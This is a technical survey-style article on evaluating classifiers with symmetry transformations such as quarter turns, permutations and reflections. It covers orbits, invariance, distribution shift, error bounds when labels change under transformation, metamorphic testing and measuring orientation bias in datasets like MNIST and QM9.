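# Testing classifiers with label-preserving symmetry transformations

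## Symmetry, orbits and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. People usually measure its accuracy on inputs labelled by hand, which takes time and money. Symmetry provides more test inputs with almost no extra work. If a change to an input cannot alter its correct label, testers can apply that change to a labelled example to get another. They do this with rotated and mirrored photographs, and the method also works on graphs, program code and multiple-choice questions.

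Suppose a square photograph of a cup standing on a table has the label "cup". Turning it clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives three more pictures, all of which still show a cup. If a classifier outputs "cup" for the upright picture and "bell" for the upside-down one, a symmetry test can mark "bell" as a mistake without anyone labelling the upside-down picture, because the original's label still applies. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) starts from the same premise, that a rotated image shows the same object. Its experiments use quarter turns because, on a square grid, these move pixels without changing their values.

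### The four turns as a group

A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) gives the rules that such a set must obey. Rotations of a picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees obey them all. Combining two of these rotations gives another in the set. For example, 90 degrees followed by 180 is 270, and 270 followed by 180 is 450, which has the same effect as 90. The set contains a transformation that does nothing, the rotation by 0 degrees. Every rotation has another that undoes it, since 270 degrees reverses 90, and 180 reverses itself. The remaining rule, associativity, requires that three rotations in a row give the same result whether the first two or the last two are combined first, which is true because adding angles is associative. Mathematicians call this group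 C4.

Many common image edits do not form a group. Rotations by 0 and 90 degrees are not a group on their own, because two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, which is not in the set. Rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction fail for the same reason, since two of them can add up to 60 degrees. Cropping fails because it has no inverse, as the removed strip cannot be recovered from what is left. A tester can still use these small rotations and crops, but the transformed versions of an input will not form a closed family.

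The group by itself consists only of the turns and the rule for combining them. What a turn does to a picture is a separate matter, and the name for it is the group action. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, define an action as a function that takes a transformation g and an input x and returns a new input gx, under two conditions. The do-nothing transformation must return x itself, and applying h and then g must give the same result as applying their combination gh once. A picture of four pixels is enough to see this. Let the top row be a, b and the bottom row c, d. A clockwise quarter turn makes the top row c, a and the bottom row d, b. A second one makes them d, c and b, a, which is what a single half turn does to the original. (One can also write each turn as a matrix that acts on the list of pixel values, and such a description by matrices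 is a representation of the group.)

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions that the group produces from it, {gx : g in G}. The cup's orbit is the four pictures. Starting from any of them gives the same four, so two orbits never partly overlap. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (Schmidt and Stober, 2025) describes the orbits as dividing up the whole space of possible images. Some orbits have fewer than four members. A pattern that looks the same after a half turn may have two, and a blank grey square has one, so turning it doesn't test the classifier.

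A function f is invariant under the group if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g and every input x. A symmetry test must distinguish the invariance of the rule that gives the correct label from the invariance of the classifier. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, assume that the labelling rule is invariant but allow the classifier's output to vary over the orbit. In the cup example, for instance, the correct label is "cup" all four times, but the classifier's output changes. When the input does not determine the label with certainty, *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (2026) states the labelling rule's invariance in terms of probabilities, requiring each label to be exactly as probable given gx as given x.

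So if a classifier gives two different outputs on one orbit, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody has labelled the photograph. Agreement doesn't prove that the outputs are correct, because a classifier that outputs "bell" for all four pictures is invariant on this orbit but misclassifies each picture.

A function is equivariant if its output changes in a known, matching way when the input changes: f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. If a program reports which way the cup's handle points, for example, a clockwise quarter turn of the photograph should change its output from "up" to "right". As Schmidt and Stober note, invariance is the special case in which the action leaves the outputs unchanged. Equivariance can also hold inside a network. The network that Hölzl and colleagues built ends in four lists of features (the numbers a network computes on the way to its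 output), one for each orientation. A quarter turn of the photograph moves each list into the next position without altering its contents.

### Other groups

Quarter turns are convenient because there are only four of them, but the same definitions cover much larger groups. Rotations of a flat picture by any angle form an infinite group, and so do translations, which slide the picture sideways or up and down. If the picture has edges, translations require a convention for what happens there. One that Jegelka and Tahmasebi use is that whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. Reflecting a picture twice restores it, so a left-right mirror and the do-nothing transformation form a group of two. Adding that mirror to the quarter turns gives a group of eight.

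Rotations in three dimensions act on solid objects and on the positions of atoms in a molecule. The order of the rotations matters. For example, tipping a book forward and then turning it to the left leaves it in a different orientation than turning it first and then tipping it.

Permutations change the order or numbering of items. There are 24 ways to order the four options of a multiple-choice question, and Tahmasebi and Weber put the number of ways to relabel a graph with 20 nodes at about 2 × 10¹⁸. A multiple-choice task can be invariant or equivariant, depending on how the answer is written. Reordering the options doesn't change an answer given as the text of the right option, but it can change an answer given as a letter. The tester then has to translate the letter back to the original order before comparing answers, as Tahmasebi and Weber do in such cases.

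Groups of this size are too large to test in full, so a tester can only sample from them. A uniform draw from a group favours no transformation over another. Each quarter turn, for example, has probability 1/4. For rotations by any angle, Chen and colleagues use the Haar measure, which makes arcs of equal width equally likely to contain the angle drawn.

### Distribution shift

What the turned photographs test is a classifier's behaviour on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. The general term is distribution shift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define it as a difference between two joint distributions of inputs X and labels Y, one for the training data and one for the data the model meets later. A joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of an input with a label, and it splits into two factors:

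P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

The first factor is how often each input appears, and the second is the rule that assigns labels to inputs. A change in the first factor alone is called covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to Shimodaira (2000). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The inputs look quite different, but a drawn cat is still labelled a cat. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift from label shift, in which some labels become more common, and concept shift, in which the rule itself changes. For example, a shop would cause concept shift if it began to file its mugs separately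 from its cups.

Turning photographs by a uniform draw changes only the first factor. Write p(x) for the probability of picture x in the training data and q(x) for its probability after the draw. Picture x can now arise from any member of its own orbit, so

q(x) = ¼ [p(x) + p(x₉₀) + p(x₁₈₀) + p(x₂₇₀)]

where x₉₀ is x after a turn by 90 degrees, and so on. All the members of an orbit end up equally likely. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes a distribution of this kind as a draw in two stages, first of an orbit and then of a point on it. As for the second factor, the rule after the draw is a weighted average of the rules at the four pictures that could have become x. If the labelling rule is invariant, those four are identical and the average is the same as before. If it is not, the average mixes different rules (a half turn makes a handwritten 6 into a 9), and the shift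 is no longer a covariate shift.

If upside-down cups never occur in the training data, the data don't determine how to label them. The claim that the rule is "the same as before" then rests entirely on what people know about cups.

An ordinary test can miss a classifier's poor accuracy on rare orientations. Suppose 94% of the photographs in a collection are upright and 2% lie in each of the other three orientations, and a classifier is right on 95% of the upright ones and 60% of the rest. On a test set with the same mix, its accuracy is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.60, or about 93%. If each photograph is first rotated by a uniformly random number of quarter turns, the accuracy is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.60, or about 69%. Only the share of each orientation differs between the two tests.

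A tester can also apply a single transformation to every input, for example by turning every photograph upside down. *LieAugmenter* (2025) studies shifts of this form and bounds the extra loss by a measure of how far the model is from equivariance under that transformation. Accuracy can change by at most the share of photographs whose output changes when they are turned, because the rest count the same before and after.

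Whether rotated copies are a distribution shift depends on the training data. Schmidt and Stober make this point about their own comparison, in which one classifier had trained on the same transformations they used for testing. There was no shift for that classifier, so its results don't measure the same thing as the other classifiers' results.

Testing a classifier under a new condition usually requires new labelled data, which tend to be scarcest where a test would be most useful. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) names the cost or difficulty of sampling certain inputs as a typical cause of covariate shift, and the same obstacle makes those inputs hard to collect for a test. Someone who knows the subject then has to label them. EU-Moths, one of the collections that Schmidt and Stober used, has 1,650 samples spread over 200 classes, and telling so many kinds of moth apart takes expertise.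 Schmidt and Stober tested on 17 rotations at each of three zoom levels, which makes 51 versions of every test photograph, all with the original's label.

The saving is real but easy to overrate, because fifty-one versions of one moth do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having photographed few moths. A known symmetry can also test a classifier only under conditions that the transformations in its group can produce. Rotations, for example, cannot show how the classifier handles cartoons if all the original images are photographs.

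### From prior knowledge to test method

Researchers studied symmetry in recognition before they used it for testing. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) describes a 1947 paper in which Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch asked how a nervous system could recognise a form across changes of pitch, size and position. According to *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert later used symmetry to show a limit of single-layer networks, and John Shawe-Taylor extended the theory to networks with several layers in 1989 and 1993. In this tradition, the engineer knew the task's symmetry before seeing any data. *Invariant pattern recognition* (Wood, 1996) reviewed the methods of the time on the explicit assumption that the symmetry group is known in advance. Symmetry tests still rely on this assumption. Meanwhile, engineers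 had begun to put this knowledge into the training data instead of the program. Chen and colleagues trace this practice, called data augmentation, back at least to Baird's 1992 generator of degraded images. By 2012 it was part of the training of AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest. Researchers later used transformed copies to look for failures. Chen and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Engstrom and co-authors showed that a well-chosen rotation alone can make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers have since done the same with text, and Tahmasebi and Weber cite several studies in which merely reordering the answer options changed language models' benchmark scores.

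## When the correct label carries over to the transformed input

One hand-made label covers a whole orbit if the function f that gives each input its correct label is invariant, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x. A tester doesn't have to check every transformation separately. For example, if quarter turns never change a label, half turns don't either, because a half turn is two quarter turns.

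When a program outputs more than a class name, the correct output may change with the input. For example, a segmentation mask marks which pixels of a photograph belong to a cup. If the photograph is rotated, the mask must be rotated too, so the rule becomes the equivariance condition f(gx) = g f(x). *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) applies this to programs that locate a person's joints in a picture. Rotating the picture should rotate the correct joint positions by the same angle about the same point. Mirroring it also requires swapping the left and right joint names, because a left wrist looks like a right wrist in the mirror image. *TigAug* (2025), which tests traffic-light detectors, uses both kinds of rule. Simulated weather and camera effects should not change the detector's output, while moving a light or changing its state should change the output to match.

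### Symmetry belongs to the task

Whether a label carries over depends on what it describes. If a chest X-ray is mirrored, the label "fracture" still applies, but a label that names the side of the fracture does not. A mirrored X-ray of a healthy chest can look like a case of dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart lies on the right. Mirroring also turns a "b" into a "d" and a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign. A half turn makes a left-pointing arrow point right, but a stop sign is still a stop sign when it is upside down.

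Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give an example from robotics. In one task, a simulated robot had to stack a green triangle on a blue cube. In another, it had to sort objects by pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Mirroring the scene mirrors the correct movement in the stacking task but not in the sorting task, because the red cube still belongs on the left.

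Testers also have to distinguish rotating a photograph from rotating the objects in it, as Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) do in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. The two are equivalent if the camera points straight down, but not if it points at a table from an angle. In that case, a label that is still correct after the objects are rotated may no longer be correct after the photograph is. For example, if the labels are "standing" and "lying", a standing cup is still standing after someone turns it around on the table, but a quarter turn of the photograph makes it look as if it were lying on its side.

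### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The 2022 paper also sorts the ways in which a model's built-in symmetry can relate to the true labels. Wang and colleagues refined this division in 2023 so that it applies to one input and one transformation at a time. Take a classifier that is invariant under some group, and let p(x) be the probability of input x in the data (or its probability density, if inputs vary continuously). For an input x that occurs in the data and a transformation g, the classifier's equivariance is

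- correct, if gx also occurs in the data and f(gx) = f(x);
- incorrect, if gx also occurs in the data but f(gx) ≠ f(x);
- extrinsic, if gx does not occur in the data, so that p(gx) = 0.

(For equivariant outputs, g f(x) replaces f(x).) Equivariance to a half turn can be correct, incorrect or extrinsic, depending on the handwritten digit. The half turn changes a 0 into another 0 (correct), a 6 into a 9 (incorrect), and a 4 into a shape that is not among the upright digits (extrinsic).

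These terms describe models, but a tester can also use them to sort test inputs. The copied label is right for the 0 but wrong for the 6, where the test will count a correct answer as a mistake. For the 4, the 2022 paper treats the true label as undefined because the data do not determine it. As with the upside-down cups, the tester has to decide whether the label stays the same. Symmetry tests depend most on this judgement for inputs like these, which is also where they are most useful, because an ordinary test set contains none of them.

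The category also depends on the dataset. Rotating a picture of parked cars by 180 degrees produces an ordinary picture if a drone took the original from above, but not if someone took it from the pavement.

### A lower bound on the error of an invariant classifier

If the true labels differ within an orbit, an invariant classifier has to get some of that orbit wrong, because it gives every member the same output. Wang and colleagues worked out the least error this causes. Suppose the classifier h outputs y on the whole of an orbit O. It is then wrong on every member z whose true label is not y, and the probability of those members is

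Σ p(z) · 1[f(z) ≠ y], summed over all z in O,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it does not. This is smallest when y is the label with the largest share of the orbit's probability, which Wang and colleagues call the majority label even if its share is below half. The error that remains is the orbit's total dissent:

k(O) = min over y of Σ p(z) · 1[f(z) ≠ y]

No output can do better on that orbit. Every input lies in exactly one orbit, so the classifier's total error is at least the sum of the dissents:

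err(h) ≥ Σ k(O), summed over all orbits

For infinite groups, such as rotations by any angle, integrals replace the sums. A classifier that outputs the majority label on every orbit has exactly this error, so proving a higher bound would require further assumptions.

Now suppose that 6s and 9s each make up 10% of the data, and that a half turn exactly exchanges them, so that each picture of a 6 becomes an equally likely picture of a 9. An invariant classifier must give both pictures in such a pair the same label, so it is wrong on at least one of them. If each picture has probability 0.001, the total dissent of the pair is 0.001. If all the pairs have this probability, there are 100 of them, and the dissents add up to 0.10. Any invariant classifier therefore errs on at least 10% of the data, however it was trained. If 6s were 12% of the data and 9s 8%, with the same shapes in the same proportions,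 the best choice would be to label every pair "6", and the bound would be 8%.

Wang and colleagues compared this bound with the accuracy of a network that is invariant under the eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections. The network got 92.5% of printed digits right, which is above the supposed ceiling of 90%, while an ordinary network got 96.6% right. Nearly all the loss came from 6s (63% right) and 9s (76% right). Wang and colleagues suggest that in some fonts a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6, so the half turn does not exactly exchange the two digits and the true ceiling is higher.

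On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the invariant network lost the most accuracy on 2s, scoring 91.8% against the ordinary network's 98.6%, because a 2 flipped top to bottom can look like a 5. A quarter turn followed by the same flip makes 4s and 7s similarly easy to confuse. A tester who had checked only rotations and set aside the 6s and 9s would still have copied wrong labels after adding reflections to the group.

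The earlier version of the bound in the 2022 paper assumes that all members of an orbit are equally likely, and its prediction matched the results of an experiment with pictures of three toy ducks. The task was to identify which of eight angles the ducks had turned by between two pictures. In one variant, the correct answer changed sign whenever the yellow duck started to the left of the orange one, so rotating the whole scene could change the answer. The sign makes no difference for turns of 0 and 180 degrees, but for the other six angles, half of each orbit has the opposite answer from the other half. The ceiling on an invariant network's accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, which is about what the network achieved.

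Confidence scores can also be inaccurate. An invariant classifier that outputs "6" with 95% confidence for both members of a 6-and-9 pair is right only half the time. It could correct this by reporting 50%, but training does not guarantee that it will. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the error bound to calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the paper's experiments, a mismatch between the model's symmetry and the data's could widen that gap.

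Calculating the bound requires knowing both f and p, which Wang and colleagues name as their theory's main limitation. A tester can still use the same arithmetic to see how a wrong symmetry affects a test. Suppose the tester adds a half-turned copy of every digit to a test set and keeps the original labels. Under the exact exchange, each picture of a 6 now appears once as an original labeled "6" and once as a turned 9 labeled "9". No classifier, invariant or not, can match both labels. Since 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the test set, the tester's mistake limits the highest possible score to 90%.

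### Is an upside-down 6 still a 6?

In *To Augment or Not to Augment*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) instead treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look alike. On this reading, an upside-down 6 is still a 6, so the label never changes within an orbit, and the only asymmetry is that upright 6s are much more common than upside-down ones. They call this distributional symmetry breaking. In functional symmetry breaking, the labelling rule itself lacks the symmetry, which is how Wang and colleagues see the 6 and the 9. Lawrence and colleagues support their reading by pointing out that classifiers can tell the two digits apart with high accuracy.

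Their reading works only if no picture is both an upright 6 and an upside-down 9, because f can assign only one label to a picture. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is nearly true of handwriting. Their invariant network gives the same output for a digit and its half-turned copy by design, so it could not use orientation. It was still right on 93.7% of handwritten 6s and 95.3% of handwritten 9s, so the shapes must differ in most cases. The much lower figures for printed digits suggest that many printed 6s and 9s coincide after a half turn, and for those Wang and colleagues' reading fits better.

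The choice determines how a tester should mark a classifier that outputs "9" for a 6 rotated by 180 degrees. The classifier has failed on an unusual orientation under Lawrence and colleagues' reading, and more training on rotated digits might help, but its answer is right under the other reading. The tester should choose between the readings based on the program's purpose. A program that reads house numbers should report the number a passer-by would see. A program that sorts loose numbered tiles, which may lie either way up, has to recover the digit the maker intended, and makers often underline 6s and 9s for this reason.

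Lawrence and colleagues contrast the digits with crystal structures, whose orientation in a data file is often only a convention. A tester can rotate the structures freely if the label is a property such as the crystal's energy.

### How testers secure the labels

One precaution is to keep the transformations small. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) limits rotations to 5 degrees in either direction. This is safe only if the tester always starts from an original picture, because repeated rotations add up. Turning a 6 by 5 degrees 36 times in the same direction makes it a 9, so at least one of those turns must change the label or make it unclear. A narrow range of angles keeps the test away from that point.

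Small changes can also add up when combined. The underwater tests apply several transformations to the same picture because a moving robot can shift, tilt and blur its view at once. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) grade each change by severity and test combinations of the grades. They suggest training a second model to estimate which combinations damage the input too much, so that users can leave those out.

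Testers can also exclude the classes or transformations for which the correct label might change, for example by leaving 6s and 9s out of half-turn tests. Arif and colleagues used shear and zoom on handwritten digits, but for German traffic signs they used only darkening, blur, overexposure and video-transmission errors, none of which can turn a left arrow into a right one.

When no simple rule separates safe inputs from unsafe ones, people have to inspect the pictures. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) did this for *RotBench*, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify how far a picture has been rotated. The correct answer is the angle of rotation, so it changes with every turn. Current models did much worse than people on sideways pictures. Some pictures have no recoverable answer, such as a plain tabletop seen from directly above, which looks much the same in all four orientations.

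To remove such pictures, Niu and colleagues filtered their images in two stages. They drew 300 at random from an existing collection, half with one main subject and half with two, and cropped them to squares so that the proportions would not reveal the angle. One annotator accepted, discarded or flagged each image, flagging those with only subtle cues to which way was up. Three evaluators then saw every flagged image in all four orientations, in shuffled order, and chose the angle from a list. Niu and colleagues dropped an image if two or more evaluators made a mistake on it. Of the first 300 images, the annotator flagged 27, and the evaluators rejected two of those.

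The evaluators later checked 25 more images of the flagged kind and rejected none, and their average accuracy was above 97% at every angle, so people can evidently do the task even on the harder images. But only one person vetted 275 of the 300 images in the main set, and that person was also one of the three evaluators. This kind of filter also suits only the question it was built for. The bare tabletop, for example, would be acceptable for asking whether the picture shows a table, even though it is useless for asking about angles.

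A generated image can be recognisable without keeping its expected label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people assess images from five test generators. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list. Automatic checkers accepted 84% of the images as valid, but the images did not always keep their expected labels. None of the generators relied on symmetries. Two altered pixels, two used generative models, and one edited a vector drawing of a handwritten digit, so the 84% figure is little evidence of how often quarter turns produce valid images. The difference between validity and label preservation still matters for symmetry tests, because a 6 rotated by a half turn is a valid image but may carry the wrong label.

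Automatic checkers have improved since then. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines 13 measures of how an altered image differs from its original and passes uncertain cases to a person. The method judged validity correctly 97% of the time on average, in tests on a public image collection and on photographs of power-grid equipment with simulated fog, rain and snow.

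Some checkers, though, can reject valid symmetry tests. The ones that Riccio and Tonella studied learn what the training data look like and reject inputs that differ from it. Such a checker could reject an upside-down cup if none appeared in training, although anyone can label it. Riccio and Tonella found that the checkers could misjudge simple images that differed from the original data but were still valid to people. A tester who relied on such a checker could discard the extrinsic cases, which an ordinary test set lacks.

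### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have a method that uses known symmetries to test programs without labels. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report about programs whose output is hard to check. A tester normally needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, but often there isn't one. For example, if a program reports the shortest route between two points in a large network, confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as the original problem.

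Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. If every link in a network works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A. A program that returns two different distances must contain an error, even if nobody knows the true distance. They also give an example with systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations leaves the solution unchanged, so the program should give the same answer before and after the swap. In the terms used here, the group permutes the equations and the correct output is invariant.

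The expected connection between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the original run the source test case and the new run the follow-up test case. The relation need not be an equality, and the transformation need not belong to a group. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) mentions database queries, where adding a filter should return a subset of the original results. Unlike rotations, filters have no inverse, so they do not form a group.

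For a classifier h and a quarter turn g, the relation is h(gx) = h(x). Metamorphic testing checks relations of this kind. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) counted it in 11 of 35 techniques, and Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) used it to look for programming errors in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*. The mapping study describes a distinction between necessary properties, whose violation means the code contains a fault, and expected properties, whose violation means only that the classifier fails to do what its users want. Invariance under quarter turns is usually an expected property of an image classifier, since a network with correct code can violate it because it learned from upright pictures.

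The term "metamorphic" now covers tests with and without labels. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a label-free test for image search, in which the top results for an altered query picture should belong to the same category as the original query. Arif and colleagues also call their tests metamorphic, but they compare each output with a known label. The two methods can give different results. A classifier that outputs "bell" for every version of a cup passes if its outputs are compared with each other but fails if they are compared with the label. If a classifier outputs "bell" for the upright cup and "cup" for the turned one, comparing the outputs reveals a violation, while comparing them with the label counts the turned picture as correct.

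Without the need for labels, a tester can use any input, including those a program receives after its release, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu already had in mind. The transformation must still be a true symmetry. They note that the reversed-route test is invalid if some links are one-way, because the distances in the two directions may then really differ. Similarly, a half turn changes the correct label of a 6, so a classifier that correctly outputs "6" before the turn and "9" after it violates the relation, and the test wrongly reports an error.

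## Why training data covers only part of each orbit

A collection of photographs seldom shows cups equally often in all four orientations. This imbalance is an example of distributional symmetry breaking, which occurs when p(gx) ≠ p(x) for some input x and some transformation g. Lawrence and colleagues contrast baseballs, which appear in photographs at every angle, with coffee mugs, which usually appear with the handle to the side. In the extreme case, each object appears in only one orientation or other standard form, and the data are called canonicalised.

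### Level cameras and centred subjects

Some versions are rare because of gravity. A cup can stand on its base, lie on its side or rest on its rim, but it can't balance on its handle. Most photographers narrow the range further by holding the camera level and centering the subject. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) call the excess of upright poses and ideal lighting in training images from the internet "photographer's bias". They give it as one reason image models fail on objects in unusual positions, but they don't measure it.

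Some studies of camera geometry also assume that cameras are level. A camera's roll is its lean to the left or right, which rotates the photograph. *A Perceptual Measure for Deep Single Image Camera Calibration* (2017) draws the roll of its simulated cameras from two bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, on the grounds that many photographs have a roll close to zero. With the widths it uses, about two thirds of the pictures lean by less than 6 degrees. *Horizon Lines in the Wild* (2016) works out which way is up in photographs from sharing websites by assuming that the cameras' average roll is zero. This assumption is weaker, because large leans to the left and right can also average zero. The method excludes photographs rotated by 90 degrees, which shows that such collections contain some.

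To measure position in the frame more directly, Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers. Almost all the photographs were close-ups with the face in the middle, so the position of the eyes and the distance between them varied little. Azulay and Weiss also ran chi-squared tests on all of ImageNet's categories and concluded that the collection is "extremely biased" in the sizes and locations of its objects.

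*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) uses the boxes that annotators drew around objects in ImageNet's validation images. For each class, it calculates the average distance from the centre of the box to the centre of the picture, and how much of the picture the box covers. Most objects are near the centre, some are further out along the horizontal or vertical axis, and very few are in the corners. The boxes cover about half the picture on average, but they include some background, so the objects cover less. Among the classes, toyshops score highest for both centring and size, and volleyballs are the least centred.

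The larger an object is in a picture, the less its position can vary. A square box that covers half of a square picture has sides 0.71 times as long as the picture's. From the middle, its centre can move left, right, up or down by at most 0.15 of the picture's width before part of the object leaves the frame. So some of the centring is a by-product of photographers getting close to their subjects. Whatever the cause, ImageNet covers only a small part of each orbit under translations, mostly the part in which the object is near the middle.

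Other image datasets share this pattern with ImageNet. Szabó and Horváth (2021) report in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* that objects are rarely at the edges of images in widely used datasets, including MNIST and MS-COCO.

Cropping can make the bias stronger. Fatima and colleagues note that people usually test models on ImageNet by resizing each photograph and keeping only the central part, which removes some of the few objects near the edges. They also describe work by Taesiri and co-authors, who cut crops from many positions in each photograph in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two collections meant to differ from ordinary training data. Accuracy was highest on the central crop, so even these harder collections tend to have their objects in the middle.

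### Orientation set by convention

For molecules, crystals and computer models of objects, the orientation in a file depends on the person or program that wrote it. ModelNet40, for example, contains 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 classes, and most recent work uses a 2016 version in which curators had already aligned the objects. QM9 contains about 133,000 small organic molecules. Its makers generated the molecules' three-dimensional shapes with CORINA, a commercial program that has options for aligning them. OC20 contains small molecules placed on catalyst surfaces, and Lawrence and colleagues think its files align these surfaces with the xy plane.

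A convention can also fix the order in which items are listed. Training a language model on crystals requires writing each crystal as text, with its atoms in a list. The list could begin with any atom, but a program that writes thousands of these files will tend to order the atoms the same way each time.

Lawrence and colleagues call an orientation of this kind user-defined. They call an orientation inherent if it helps determine what the object is, as with 6 and 9. If the orientation is only a convention, rotated inputs can occur in practice. For example, another laboratory's software may store the same crystal at a different angle, and a model that fails on rotated crystals could then fail on that laboratory's files. If the orientation is inherent, rotating the input may change its label or produce an input that users will never submit.

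Orientations caused by gravity don't fit either description neatly. A cup stands upright for a physical reason, but its orientation carries information only about some labels, such as "standing" and "lying".

### A classifier test for symmetry in a dataset

Lawrence and colleagues measure distributional symmetry breaking by training a network to recognise transformed inputs. They first split the dataset at random into two halves and leave one unchanged. To each input in the other half, they apply a transformation drawn uniformly from the group. They then replace the original labels with 0 for inputs from the unchanged half and 1 for inputs from the transformed half. They train a small network to predict these new labels on part of the data, and the measure is its accuracy on a held-out part.

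If all versions in each orbit are equally likely, the transformation doesn't change the distribution, and no classifier can reliably do better than 50%. If the data contain only upright photographs, a sideways one must come from the transformed half. The classifier still can't reach 100% with quarter turns, because a uniform draw leaves a quarter of the transformed half, or an eighth of the dataset, upright. These photographs look just like the untouched ones, so the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%.

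The general formula for one orbit follows from the same reasoning. Suppose that an orbit has r versions and that version i has a share θᵢ of the original data. In the mixed dataset, version i comes from the untouched half with probability θᵢ/2 and from the transformed half with probability 1/(2r). The best classifier chooses the likelier half, so it is wrong with the smaller of these two probabilities. Adding up the errors over all versions gives the best possible accuracy:

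m = 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ), summed over i = 1 to r

For quarter turns, r is 4 and 1/r is 0.25. If each version has a share of 0.25, the sum is 1 and m is 0.5. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55, so m is 1 − 0.275 = 0.725. If only one version appears, the sum is 0.25 and m is 0.875.

A result can be near the maximum even when the data includes some of the other versions. For the earlier collection, with 94% of photographs upright and 2% in each other orientation, the formula gives 0.845. A real classifier with a few percentage points of avoidable error could produce the same number on data with only upright photographs.

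Lawrence and colleagues applied the test to several standard datasets. Where they report more than one run, the table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Dataset | Transformations | Accuracy of the classifier | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | quarter turns | 86.9–87.5% | 87.5% |
| ModelNet40 (computer models of objects) | rotations in three dimensions | 92.5–96.6% | 100% |
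| QM9 (small molecules) | rotations in three dimensions | 97.6–98.3% | 100% |
| OC20, molecule with surface | rotations in three dimensions | 99.3% | 100% |
| OC20, molecule alone | rotations in three dimensions | 96.5% | 100% |

MNIST has the lowest accuracy, but it is at or close to the maximum possible for that dataset, so its digits are almost fully canonicalised with respect to quarter turns. The maximum is higher for the other datasets because their group is infinite, and a random rotation almost never leaves an object unchanged. The results for those datasets show strongly preferred orientations, though not necessarily a single orientation per object. For atom order, Lawrence and colleagues trained a small language model to tell reordered crystal descriptions from the originals, which it did with 95% accuracy.

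The imbalance can vary widely within one dataset. In rMD17, a dataset of simulated molecular movements, the classifier recognised rotated aspirin molecules with 98% accuracy but rotated ethanol molecules with only 80%. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the starting conditions of the simulations and the shapes of the molecules explain the gap.

Small parts of an object can also appear in more orientations than the whole. A table usually stands upright in the data, for instance, but small flat patches of its surface face in several directions. The training data can therefore cover much more of a part's orbit than of the whole object's. When Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9's molecules into small neighbourhoods of bonded atoms, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 66%. Accuracy also fell for ModelNet40's objects, which are stored as clouds of 1,024 points, from about 97% on whole objects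 to 82% on patches of 100 neighbouring points and 56% on patches of 10.

Two control experiments support the method. When Lawrence and colleagues randomly rotated every molecule in QM9, accuracy was 50%, as it should be for symmetric data. It was 99.9% when they aligned every molecule themselves. Results on MNIST also followed the formula when they rotated only a fraction of the digits.

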